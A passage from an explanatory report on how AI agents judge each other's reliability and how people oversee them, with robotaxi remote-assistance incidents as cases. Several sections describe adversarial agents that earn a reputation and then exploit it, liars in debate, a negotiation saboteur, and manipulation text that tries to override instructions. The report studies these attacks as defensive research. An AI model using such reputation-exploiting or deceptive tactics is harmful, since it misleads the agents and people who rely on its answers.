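| Two steps, reward for the final answer only | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two steps, extra reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

The separation matters as much as the reward. When the researchers added the same reward to one-step training, answers-only maths accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% because the model learned to use the current answers to guess which peer was reliable.

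A larger test used four peers and harder questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In the adversarial version, a single model wrote all four peers' answers and planted errors in three of them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.8% on MMLU-Pro when it saw the peers' reasoning but no history, and 98.9% with the two-step method. Gemini 3 Pro's score on GPQA rose from 90% to 100%, although that test had only 40 questions. After training, Qwen 3-4B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 81.1% for the much larger Qwen 3-30B without history.

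Gains were smaller when the peers were four different models all trying to answer correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did worse with the history than without it. The best peer in that version was Gemini 3 Flash, which Zhou and colleagues suspect had little knowledge that Gemini 3 Pro lacked.

The past rounds came without an answer key, so a model had to grade its peers' old answers itself. In the example about sound, the earlier questions covered the first day of spring, auditors' liability, management theory, zinc supplements and a Chinese poem. An agent that knows a few of those answers can tell which peers tend to be right, even if it knows no physics. The stronger models, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the reliable peer in at least 93% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 85% on GPQA. The two small Qwen 3 models did so in only 40% to 53% of cases on GPQA, where guessing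 would give 25%, presumably because the old questions were too hard for them as well.

Relying on a peer's record creates a new danger, because an attacker could exploit it by first answering five questions honestly. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0% on GPQA in one version, although it scores 90% on the same questions by itself. As they argue, the fall shows that the model now uses the history. But under the beta method, five good answers out of five give an estimated reliability of only 0.86, with a 95% lower bound of 0.61, so a model that is right 90% of the time by itself has no good reason to defer to such a peer. GPT-5-mini lost at most 10 points in any version of the swap, perhaps because it did more checking of its own.

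### Σ-Mem: a record weighted by the type of question

Five rounds in a prompt make a very short record. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a longer one outside the model and update it after every question. Their system converts each question into a direction φ, a list of numbers with length 1, so that similar questions point in similar directions. For each peer it stores a square table of numbers, M, which starts at zero. After each answer:

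new M = γ × old M + η × c × φφᵀ

Here c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, γ is a forgetting factor, and η sets the weight of a new case. A peer's score on a new question is φᵀMφ, where φ is the new question's direction. Expanding this gives a sum over all past cases. Each case contributes η times its forgetting weight times the square of its similarity to the new question, added for a right answer and subtracted for a wrong one.

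For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and η is 1, and a peer gets a maths question right and then an unrelated history question wrong. Its score is 0.9 for the next maths question, −1 for the next history question, and −0.05 for a question halfway between the two subjects. The designer gets a separate record for each subject without having to decide where one subject ends and the next begins.

A second table records which peers tend to be right on the same questions. A system can use the scores to choose a peer before any peer has answered, to weight the peers' votes, or to adjust a central model's internal state while that model judges each answer.

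Feng and colleagues used three peers that were good at maths, questions about documents, and programming. On six unfamiliar benchmarks, weighted voting scored about 60.9%, against 59.1% for a simple majority and 57.5% for always using the best single peer. The best result, 61.3%, came from adjusting the central model Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 60.0% without the memory. These gains are small, but the gains were much larger when the researchers changed which peer was reliable. In the most extreme setting, the smallest central model's score rose from 46.2% to 71.1%.

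The memory lowered the performance of four of the five central models by 2 to 4 points when half the history pointed to one peer and half to another. Feng and colleagues say the memory accurately reflected an ambiguous history. That is fair, but a better design would tell the central model that the history was ambiguous. A score near zero can mean either no evidence or balanced evidence, which is also a flaw in Marsh's scale. An opinion in subjective logic would distinguish the two.

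### MiniRep: checking the answer before counting the vote

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after reading each other's, and then combine the answers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the last step when some agents have built up a good reputation in order to exploit it. In its example, ten agents try to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three dishonest agents with good records give (3, 1). If votes are weighted by reputation alone, the dishonest agents win as soon as each has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one.

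MiniRep therefore examines the current answers as well:

1. It gives each answer a quality score, based on its agreement with the other answers and on a small language model's view of whether it is correct. Agents that run on the same model don't count as independent support for each other.
2. A separate program looks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tries to override instructions.
3. MiniRep adjusts each agent's historical weight using these results, caps the total weight of agents that share a model, and selects seven of the ten agents to vote.
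4. Once the final answer is fixed, it updates every agent's record using the same results.

Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including EigenTrust and the beta method, on 100 tasks of each type. In the attacks, three of the ten agents were dishonest. On competition maths, MiniRep averaged 62.0% under attack, against 54.4% for the best alternative. It also led without an attack, at 66.8% against 59.3%. On Python programming, it led by only 0.2 points under attack, and without an attack it was 1.8 points behind the best alternative. Dishonest agents that build a reputation before attacking are the hardest for a system based on records to handle. In eight tests of this kind, on programming tasks with mostly strong agents, MiniRep did better than every alternative in five and tied for best in two.

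The comparison covers complete systems, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from an agent's record and how much from checking its current answer. The maths gain without attackers suggests that much of it came from the checks. The agents didn't debate, because every method received the same stored answers. Agreement raises an answer's quality score, so a group of agents that make the same mistake can all improve their records.

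### RAPS: merging reputations without a centre

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS ("reputation-aware publish-subscribe"). It borrows from ad-hoc radio networks, whose members relay messages without central control. Each agent declares what kinds of message it can handle, and the sender's software looks for agents whose declarations match.

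In RAPS, every agent runs a watchdog, a language model that marks each message from a peer as 0 if it is useful and 1 if it contains an error or other misbehaviour. The agent uses these marks to estimate how often the peer misbehaves, using a beta estimate with a forgetting factor of 0.9. A higher score is therefore worse, and an agent sends work only to peers that score below 0.7. A new peer starts at 0.5. One bad message raises its score to 0.68, and a second raises it to 0.77, which excludes it. The limit is still lenient, since a peer that misbehaves in six messages out of ten would stay below it on average.

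An agent can also ask witnesses about a peer. It first tests how far the witness's estimate is from its own:

deviation = |witness's mean − own mean| / √(witness's variance + own variance)

Suppose an agent has counts of 3 bad and 7 good for a peer, including the starting values, so its estimate is 0.3. A witness with counts of 4 bad and 6 good has an estimate of 0.4. If the limit on deviation is 2, the agent accepts this witness's report, which has a deviation of 0.5, but rejects a report with counts of 9 bad and 1 good, which has a deviation of 3.6. The agent then adds a fraction of the accepted report's counts to its own. With a fraction of 0.1, its counts become 3.4 and 7.6, and its estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

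Unlike TRAVOS, which judges a witness by the accuracy of its earlier reports, this test judges a witness by whether it agrees with the agent. An agent that wrongly trusts a peer may therefore reject accurate warnings. The published rule also accepts any witness whose score is above a cut-off, although a high score marks a bad witness, so anyone who builds the system should reverse the inequality.

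Li and colleagues tested teams of five on general-knowledge questions and told some of the agents to lie:

| Liars among five agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Ordinary debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

Reputation made a very large difference once liars were in the majority. But the underlying model scored 81.7% on its own, so a team with three liars did about as well as one agent working alone. The watchdogs ran on the same model, so they could often work out the right answer themselves. Constant liars are also easier to catch than agents that lie only once, when lying benefits them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable at the start, before the watchdogs have gathered enough evidence.

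### What each method learns from

The formulas matter less than where the verdicts on past work come from.

| Method | How it judges past work | When it is likely to misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Context Learning | The model marks its peers' old answers itself | The old questions are too hard for the model |
| Σ-Mem | An outside source supplies a right or wrong label for each peer's answer | Labels are wrong, late or missing |
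| MiniRep | Agreement among agents, a small verifier and a check for manipulation | Most agents make the same mistake |
| RAPS | A language-model watchdog, plus reports from other agents | The watchdog has the same blind spots as the agents it judges |

Σ-Mem needs better feedback at run time than the other three methods, although training the first method still requires known answers and a peer known to be reliable. In Σ-Mem's tests, accuracy rose as the share of labelled questions increased from 5% to 100%. A company can get many of the labels for coding agents from automated tests, but it may wait a year for each label on a market forecast, and by then it may have replaced the model that made the forecast.

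### Spotting the saboteur but losing the deal

An accurate trust estimate is also useless if the agent doesn't act on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents that negotiated on behalf of different organisations. For each deal, the agents had to choose one of four options on each of five issues, such as a project's budget and location. Each agent had private preferences and a minimum it should accept, and a proposal passed if four of the five agreed. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail.

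The same five agents played 20 games of up to 15 rounds each, and the researchers repeated this series ten times for each condition. Every game had several deals that met all four honest agents' minimums, so those agents never needed the saboteur's vote. After each game, the agents read the public record and updated their trust scores for one another. In one version, they counted good and bad conduct, and a program applied the beta method to the counts. In the others, they followed a fixed rubric or chose their own criteria. Only the scores carried over to the next game.

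In the main setting, where the honest agents included two hard bargainers, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. No single scoring method was best for both of the main models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. The beta method was the most dependable, with detection rates above 89% in every condition of that setting.

But giving agents the scores without advice did not significantly raise the number of deals in any condition. The researchers then added instructions on how to interpret the scores and use them in proposals and votes. These are the results for Grok with the beta method and one hard bargainer:

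| What the honest agents had | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores without advice | 35.5% |
| The same scores with advice | 66.0% |
| Scores formed and used with advice | 68.5% |
| Advice, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, but random scores | 55.5% |

The second and third rows use identical scores, so the 30.5-point gain between them comes entirely from the advice. The last two rows show that advice helps much less without real information about the other agents. Gemini was often better than Grok at identifying the saboteur, but with two hard bargainers, Gemini's trust scores made no significant difference to the number of deals, with or without advice.

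The voting rule explains many of the failures. Two rejections block a proposal, so if the saboteur is sure to reject, any one honest agent can block the deal, and a hard bargainer that holds out for slightly more will do so. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed games in which Gemini had trust scores, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely (in 0.8% of cases) noted in its private reasoning that its own vote was now decisive.

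A designer could put that inference into ordinary code instead of relying on the model to make it. The program would count the expected votes and alert the agent when a rejection would end the deal, much as the taxi compares its trust estimate with a precalculated threshold.

Sarker and colleagues focused on models with room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in about 95% of games without trust scores, though about 15% of GPT-5.4-Mini's deals left an agent with less than its minimum. The gap between trust and agreement may therefore be a weakness of particular models. The study also had only one saboteur, which didn't adapt its tactics to the scores.

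### Easier than real work

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could score the methods. But a market report or a software design has no single right answer, and two good agents may reasonably disagree about it.

The peers were also unusually easy to tell apart. In the first tests of *Epistemic Context Learning*, one was always right and the other always wrong. If one agent is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the better agent will have more correct answers after five questions in only 49% of cases. They will tie in 34%, and the worse agent will be ahead in 17%. A model that names the most trustworthy peer on that evidence will often be wrong, and it would do better to report that it can't tell.

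A peer's reliability also varies by subject. One that correctly answers questions about the start of spring and Chinese poetry may still be bad at physics. Σ-Mem accounts for this, but only after it has labelled cases from similar questions.

The models tested also limit these findings. The tests that showed models ignoring history used models with about 3 billion parameters, and Σ-Mem's largest central model had 9 billion. The strongest models that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now about a year old. Newer models may resist bad arguments better, though they may also write more persuasive ones. The teams were also small, usually three to ten agents, so the results provide little evidence about projects in which hundreds of agents pass work to one another.

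### Checking the work or rating the worker

An agent that can check another agent's work has much less need to judge that agent's reliability. A check tests the current answer and doesn't depend on a track record, so it works even if the other agent is new or its owner has just replaced its model. It also catches an agent that behaved well on earlier tasks so that it could cheat on a later one.

The value of a record depends on how good the check is. Suppose one coding agent writes a correct program 94% of the time and another 60%, and a set of tests passes all correct programs and catches a certain share of the faulty ones. The table gives the probability that a program that passes the tests is correct.

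| Agent's past reliability | No check | Tests catch 80% of faults | Tests catch 99% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.882 | 0.993 |

Without tests, the agents are 34 percentage points apart. The weaker tests reduce the difference to about 10 points, and the better ones to less than 1. The company would still prefer the first agent because it would have to send back fewer programs, but it would no longer rely on that agent's reputation to get correct ones.

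When both of Qwen's peers were wrong, it got 48.7% of the maths questions right if it could read their reasoning and 5.4% if it saw only their answers. A peer's reasoning can mislead an agent, but the agent can also check it. MiniRep and RAPS both examine the current work before they update a reputation, and that examination may contribute as much to their results as the reputation records do.

The strongest objection is that many claims can't be checked with reasonable effort. Feng and colleagues built Σ-Mem for cases such as a question about a document that the central model can't see. If three agents have read the document and disagree about it, their past accuracy may be the best evidence available. A weak check can also create false confidence. Tests cover only the faults somebody thought of, and a language model that reviews another's work may make the same errors.

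Records are still useful when checks are possible, because they help a company decide which agent gets a task and how closely to inspect the result. Every check also adds a case to the record. For example, if agents summarise confidential files that the central model may not read, a person with access can open a random few each week and compare them with the summaries. Those comparisons supply the labels that a system like Σ-Mem needs to judge the summaries of files nobody opens.

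## Deciding when a person authorises, answers or overrules

The person who opens a few confidential files each week checks the agents' work after it is done. People can also set an agent's limits before it starts, answer its questions while it works, or stop it. A designer who promises "a human in the loop" still has to decide which of these jobs the human will do, because each needs different knowledge and allows a different amount of time.

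### Four roles for people

| Role | Example | What the person knows | Time to decide | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | A taxi company, or a customer with a $200 limit | The goal and the acceptable risk, but not every situation that will come up | Hours or days, in advance | The goal and the limits |
| Supervisor | A fleet manager who can suspend the service | The state of many agents, in little detail | Minutes | Stopping the agents in time, if the warnings arrive |
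| Adviser | A remote assistant who answers a car's question | The question and the car's camera images | Seconds | The accuracy of the answer |
| Official or bystander | A police officer directing traffic, or a cyclist waving the taxi on | The scene at first hand, but not how the car will read a signal | Seconds | The signal, but not the car's response |

In the crossing example, no adviser could have helped the taxi decide about the van. The taxi had 4.8 seconds to decide whether to brake, and a person who has just received pictures of an unfamiliar junction usually needs longer. Only the principal had a say, having chosen the required reliability and the approach speeds months earlier.

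Some roles outrank others. A police officer's signal to stop overrides the passenger's wish to reach the airport, and a remote assistant can't authorise a car to do something its owner or the law doesn't allow.

In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that someone who merely accepts a platform's general terms has not properly authorised an agent to act for her. A signed mandate proves only that she agreed to certain limits. She must also be able to choose which activities she hands over, withdraw permission, find out what the agent did and why, and contest the result.

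### Google DeepMind's delegation framework

How closely a person should oversee an agent depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for deciding this. The framework draws on studies of human organisations, but the paper reports no test of whether agents that follow the framework do better.

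They list eleven characteristics of a task, three of which largely determine the level of oversight. *Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. Automated tests can check a program, but open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human review. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. A person can easily discard a draft email but can't undo sending one. *Criticality* is how much harm a failure would do.

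A company could let its coding agent correct a spelling mistake in a test copy of the program without asking, because tests will catch an error and nothing has reached customers. The agent would need a person's approval to delete customer records. If it writes a market report, which is hard to check but harmless until someone acts on it, a person should read it before it leaves the company.

Similarly, under the framework an agent can hold standing permission for routine, reversible work, but it gets access for critical work only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person approves. If a reversible subtask fails, the system may automatically give it to another agent, but it must stop or call a person if the failed subtask is irreversible and critical.

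Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to keep dividing a task until they can verify every piece. This would reduce the need for human review, but it has limits, because a market report can reach a foolish conclusion even if every figure in it is correct.

Managers call the number of agents one person can oversee the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues say designers need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error, and that the number depends on the task. If a supervisor has 40 minutes an hour for requests, and each agent sends two an hour that take five minutes each, she can oversee at most four agents. The true number is lower because she also needs time to recall what each agent was doing.

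**Why agents may not challenge a request.** In aviation, a large difference in rank can stop a junior pilot from pointing out a captain's mistake. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar among language-model agents, which tend to agree with whoever instructs them. The instructing agent may also overestimate the other agent's abilities. The researchers also borrow the term *zone of indifference* from management research, meaning the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. A language model's zone is wide because it usually complies with anything its safety training doesn't rule out.

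A person's intent can get lost as agents pass a request along. Suppose a woman asks her assistant for a quiet hotel near the hospital where her mother is having surgery. The assistant asks a travel agent for a room within a kilometre of the hospital for under £120. The travel agent asks a booking agent for the cheapest match, which turns out to be a non-refundable room above a nightclub. The travel and booking agents both met the requests they received, but the assistant had left out "quiet". If each handover preserves the intent 95% of the time, five in a row preserve it only 77% of the time.

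The framework's remedy is a *liability firebreak*, a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. In the hotel example, the travel agent might have to make this choice before it pays for a non-refundable room. A firebreak gives somebody a reason to check, but an agent can't pay compensation itself, so a company with enough money has to cover the agent's liability. Passing the original request along with each instruction would be an easier way to keep the word "quiet" from being lost.

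### When asking is worth the wait

An agent should escalate when the expected loss that a person's answer avoids is greater than the cost of asking and waiting. Let q be the probability that the agent's planned action is wrong, L the resulting loss, and v the share of such errors that a person would catch. Let a be the cost of the person's time, w the cost of each second of delay, and t the expected wait in seconds. The agent should ask when:

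q × v × L > a + w × t

Suppose the taxi reaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. It estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that going ahead would cause a £5,000 crash, which is an expected loss of 50 pence. If a remote assistant would catch 80% of such errors, asking reduces that loss by 40 pence. Thirty seconds of the assistant's time at £18 an hour costs 15 pence, and the passenger's 30-second wait costs another 15, so the taxi should ask.

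Asking a person costs more than it saves once the expected wait for an answer passes 50 seconds. If the stopped taxi is also holding up ten other people, even a 30-second wait costs £1.65, so the taxi should treat the junction as a four-way stop and go when its turn comes. An agent therefore needs to know how long an answer will take and who else is waiting.

The rule compares asking with going ahead. If the taxi would otherwise stay stopped, the rule should instead weigh the value of getting it moving again against the assistant's time.

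A bigger weakness is that the agent estimates q itself. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes Waymo cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones, in some cases because they did not recognise the zones. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask about it. Some triggers for escalation, such as a fixed list of actions that always need approval, should therefore not depend on the agent's own doubt.

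### Staffing for the average and for the bad day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles and a person takes 30 seconds to answer each request from a vehicle. If each vehicle sends 0.2 requests an hour, the company gets 200 requests an hour, which take 6,000 seconds to answer and keep about 1.7 people busy. If each vehicle sends six requests an hour, answering them keeps 50 people busy.

A careful manager might put five people on duty, three times the average need. As long as cars request help independently, only about 3% of requests will come when everyone is busy. But a power cut makes all the cars request help at the same time. If a six-hour cut once a year brings six requests per vehicle-hour, the yearly average rises only from 0.2 to 0.204, so a manager looking at the average would have almost no warning of it.

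Five people can answer 600 requests an hour. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks after every ten minutes of driving and then waits for an answer, requests arrive faster than people can answer them until only 100 cars are moving. The other 900 stand still, each waiting about an hour and a half. About 855 are already standing still after the first half-hour. With ten people answering, 800 cars would still be stopped.

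### Remote assistance at Waymo

Waymo's remote assistants mainly advise its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond when a car requests information and don't monitor cars continuously. The car can use or reject their advice. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and about 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

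In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could handle up to 2.8 requests per vehicle each hour. Nobody outside the company can tell how much spare capacity that leaves. Senator Edward J. Markey's office surveyed seven American companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

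All seven also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The assistant was in Michigan, so the concern Markey's office raises about overseas staff doesn't explain this mistake.

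The car had made the right decision before it asked. A better design would treat the assistant's answer as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the bus was loading, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is still 32%, far too high for the car to pass the bus. A second, independent "No" would lower it to about 2%, and even then the car might do better to wait for the bus to leave.

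### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

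Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. Signals began to fail at noon, and the company reported no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume. Cars had to wait until somebody answered, some of them at the dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, a definition the regulator set. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

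The delays also affected people who had never chosen to rely on Waymo. According to SFCTA, the company's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

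Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the rule that made each car wait for an answer was part of the design. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made things worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered could matter as much as how many answers they gave.

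Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. Its main fixes reduce the number of requests. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly rise, and Waymo can mark a whole district as blacked out so that the cars there have the context to decide more for themselves. A person can then answer once for the outage instead of hundreds of times for individual cars. But a wrong answer also reaches every car in the district.

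### Obeying a police officer

When traffic lights fail, police officers often direct traffic by hand. An officer directing a self-driving car is neither its principal nor its adviser, and usually has no way to check whether it has interpreted the signals correctly.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over how they responded to traffic officers' hand signals. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's recall notice, says the recall covered cars with the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems and software older than the 17 September release. After stopping for an officer's signals, these cars might move again and enter the intersection without permission. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the number appears to be Waymo's entire fleet.

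The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. In both cases the car recognised the instruction but failed to keep to it. One remedy is to store "stop" as an order that stays in force until the car sees a clear release. If a lorry hides the officer, the car should wait, and ask an adviser if the wait gets long.

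A car also can't verify an officer's gesture by a digital signature. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer sends it onto a motorway where it isn't allowed to drive. The consequences of a mistake suggest that the car should need stronger evidence to go than to stop. Stopping unnecessarily usually delays it by a few seconds, so it should stop for almost anyone who signals it to. It should cross a red light only if it has good evidence that the person is an official and it can see that the way is clear, because obeying a false signal to go can cause a crash. If an official's directions conflict with the limits on where the car may drive, it should stop somewhere harmless and ask what to do.

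### More approval or less

People who want more human approval can point out that a person often knows things the agent doesn't. Someone who hears that the power is out across the city can tell that a dark traffic signal isn't a local fault. People can also do things the agent can't. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. And if an action is irreversible, it is worth waiting a minute for a real chance of catching a mistake.

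The argument against requiring human approval is that approval under pressure may add delay but little safety. Tomašev and colleagues warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. But if agents handle all the routine work, people see only the hardest cases and lose the experience they need to judge them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, to keep their skills up.

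How a company uses a reviewer's time can matter more than whether it has a reviewer. Suppose its agents take 1,000 actions a day, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer has 100 minutes. If she reviews everything, she has six seconds per action and might catch 20% of the errors, or two. If the company can instead pick out the 100 riskiest actions, and these include eight of the ten errors, she has a minute for each action and might catch 80% of the eight, or about six. The result depends on how well the company selects, and she never sees the two errors outside the selection.

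The robotaxi record provides more support for having people approve selected actions than for having them approve everything. In San Francisco, confirmations that worked in small outages helped to jam the streets in a large one, and in Austin a person's quick answer overruled a car's correct decision. But the cars also made their own errors with buses and police officers, so removing people wouldn't make the cars safe. Claims Journal reports that most of the school-bus violations under investigation happened after Waymo had deployed its software fix. People are probably most useful where they have time to think, which means setting limits, approving irreversible actions and deciding when to suspend a service.

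Responsibility should follow the same division. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the *moral crumple zone*, in which a company places a person in the chain mainly to take the blame. An assistant with thirty seconds and one camera view can be held responsible for reading the picture carefully, but the company must answer for the wording of the question, the length of the queue and the car's decision to act on a single reply.

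### When nobody answers

A request for help needs a time limit and a fallback that the designer chooses in advance. Several companies told Markey's office that if a car can't reach an assistant in time, it goes into a *minimal risk condition*, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. The office notes that this assumes the car can get there without help. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for this condition, because a car that pauses in a lane of traffic, where a human driver would not, hasn't reached safety.

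When no one answers, the right fallback depends on which mistake is worse. A car waiting at a school bus should stay where it is, but a car at a traffic light that is out can treat the junction as a four-way stop, as human drivers do.

A time limit also keeps the queue short. In the example with 1,000 cars and five assistants, suppose each car goes ahead under the four-way-stop rule if it gets no answer within a minute. Each car then drives for ten minutes and waits for at most one, so about 90 cars are standing still at any moment instead of 900.

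The fallback must also work without a connection. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down the wireless networks, the cars could not have received remote assistance. Software agents usually have an easier choice. While waiting for approval to send a contract, an agent can save the draft and continue with other work, but it should never treat an unanswered request as consent.

### When two principals disagree

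Escalation works less well when the conflict is between two agents' principals. In the Austin standoff, each car could have asked an assistant at its own company. But an assistant who sees only one car's cameras and has no link to the other company can mostly just guess. If the two assistants independently tell their cars to go half the time, both cars will go or both will wait in half of all cases. More staff wouldn't help. The companies need a shared tie-breaking rule, such as letting the vehicle on the right go first, or a direct line between their control rooms.

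The cars must also apply the common rule even when it disadvantages their own passengers. If companies could tell their cars to ignore the rule for urgent trips, every company would have a reason to call its trips urgent. A public authority therefore has to set any exceptions, such as priority for ambulances.

Software agents often have time for a proper dispute. If a customer's agent says the $199 headphones are faulty and the shop's agent denies it, asking the customer and the shop may only confirm that they disagree. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent doing the work places a deposit with a neutral party before it starts. Anyone who challenges the result must match the deposit, and if software can't settle the matter, a panel of people or agents decides who gets the money. During the dispute, neither agent should do anything the panel couldn't reverse. The shop could take the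 headphones back for inspection, for example, but shouldn't destroy them.

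## Matching people's trust to the machines' reliability

A fleet manager who can suspend a service, or a remote assistant who can overrule a car, also has to judge how far to rely on the machines. *Over-reliance* is accepting a machine's action that the person should have stopped or checked, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a good one. Either mistake can make a good trust mechanism between machines ineffective.

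Suppose a fleet's taxis make 1,000 decisions about other vehicles, and 990 are right. A supervisor who approves everything leaves all ten errors. One who distrusts the cars might catch five of the errors but also overrule 5% of the good decisions, which brings the total to about 55 errors. A supervisor who catches half the errors improves the result only if she overrules fewer than about one good decision in 200. If the cars get 999 decisions right, that limit becomes about one in 2,000.

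### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Most later work on matching trust to reliability starts from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It describes pilots who failed to take over as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

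Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, so an operator can trust a system but not rely on it because she has no time to switch it on. Drawing on earlier work, including a 1987 paper by Muir, they call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add two requirements. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes good systems from bad ones. A supervisor has poor resolution if her trust is 0.80 for a fleet with a reliability of 0.70 and only 0.85 for one with a reliability of 0.99. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If a supervisor trusts a car equally in sun and snow, her trust may be right on average, but she will rely on the car too much in snow and too little in sun.

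People base their trust in automation on what it has done, how it works and why its designers built it. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of these can be fragile.

### Inferring trust from answers and behaviour

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they estimate it, most often with questionnaires. Answering the questions interrupts the work. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) mention a standard 14-item scale, but warn that people read the same words differently and have different ideas of what a robot is.

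A supervisor's interventions give evidence of how much she trusts a robot, and recording them doesn't interrupt her. The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo; Xu and Dudek, 2015) treats trust as a hidden quantity that links the robot's performance to the person's behaviour. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) lists OPTIMo's inputs as whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, and any trust ratings or changes in trust that she reported. But a lack of intervention doesn't always indicate trust, because the supervisor may be busy with something else.

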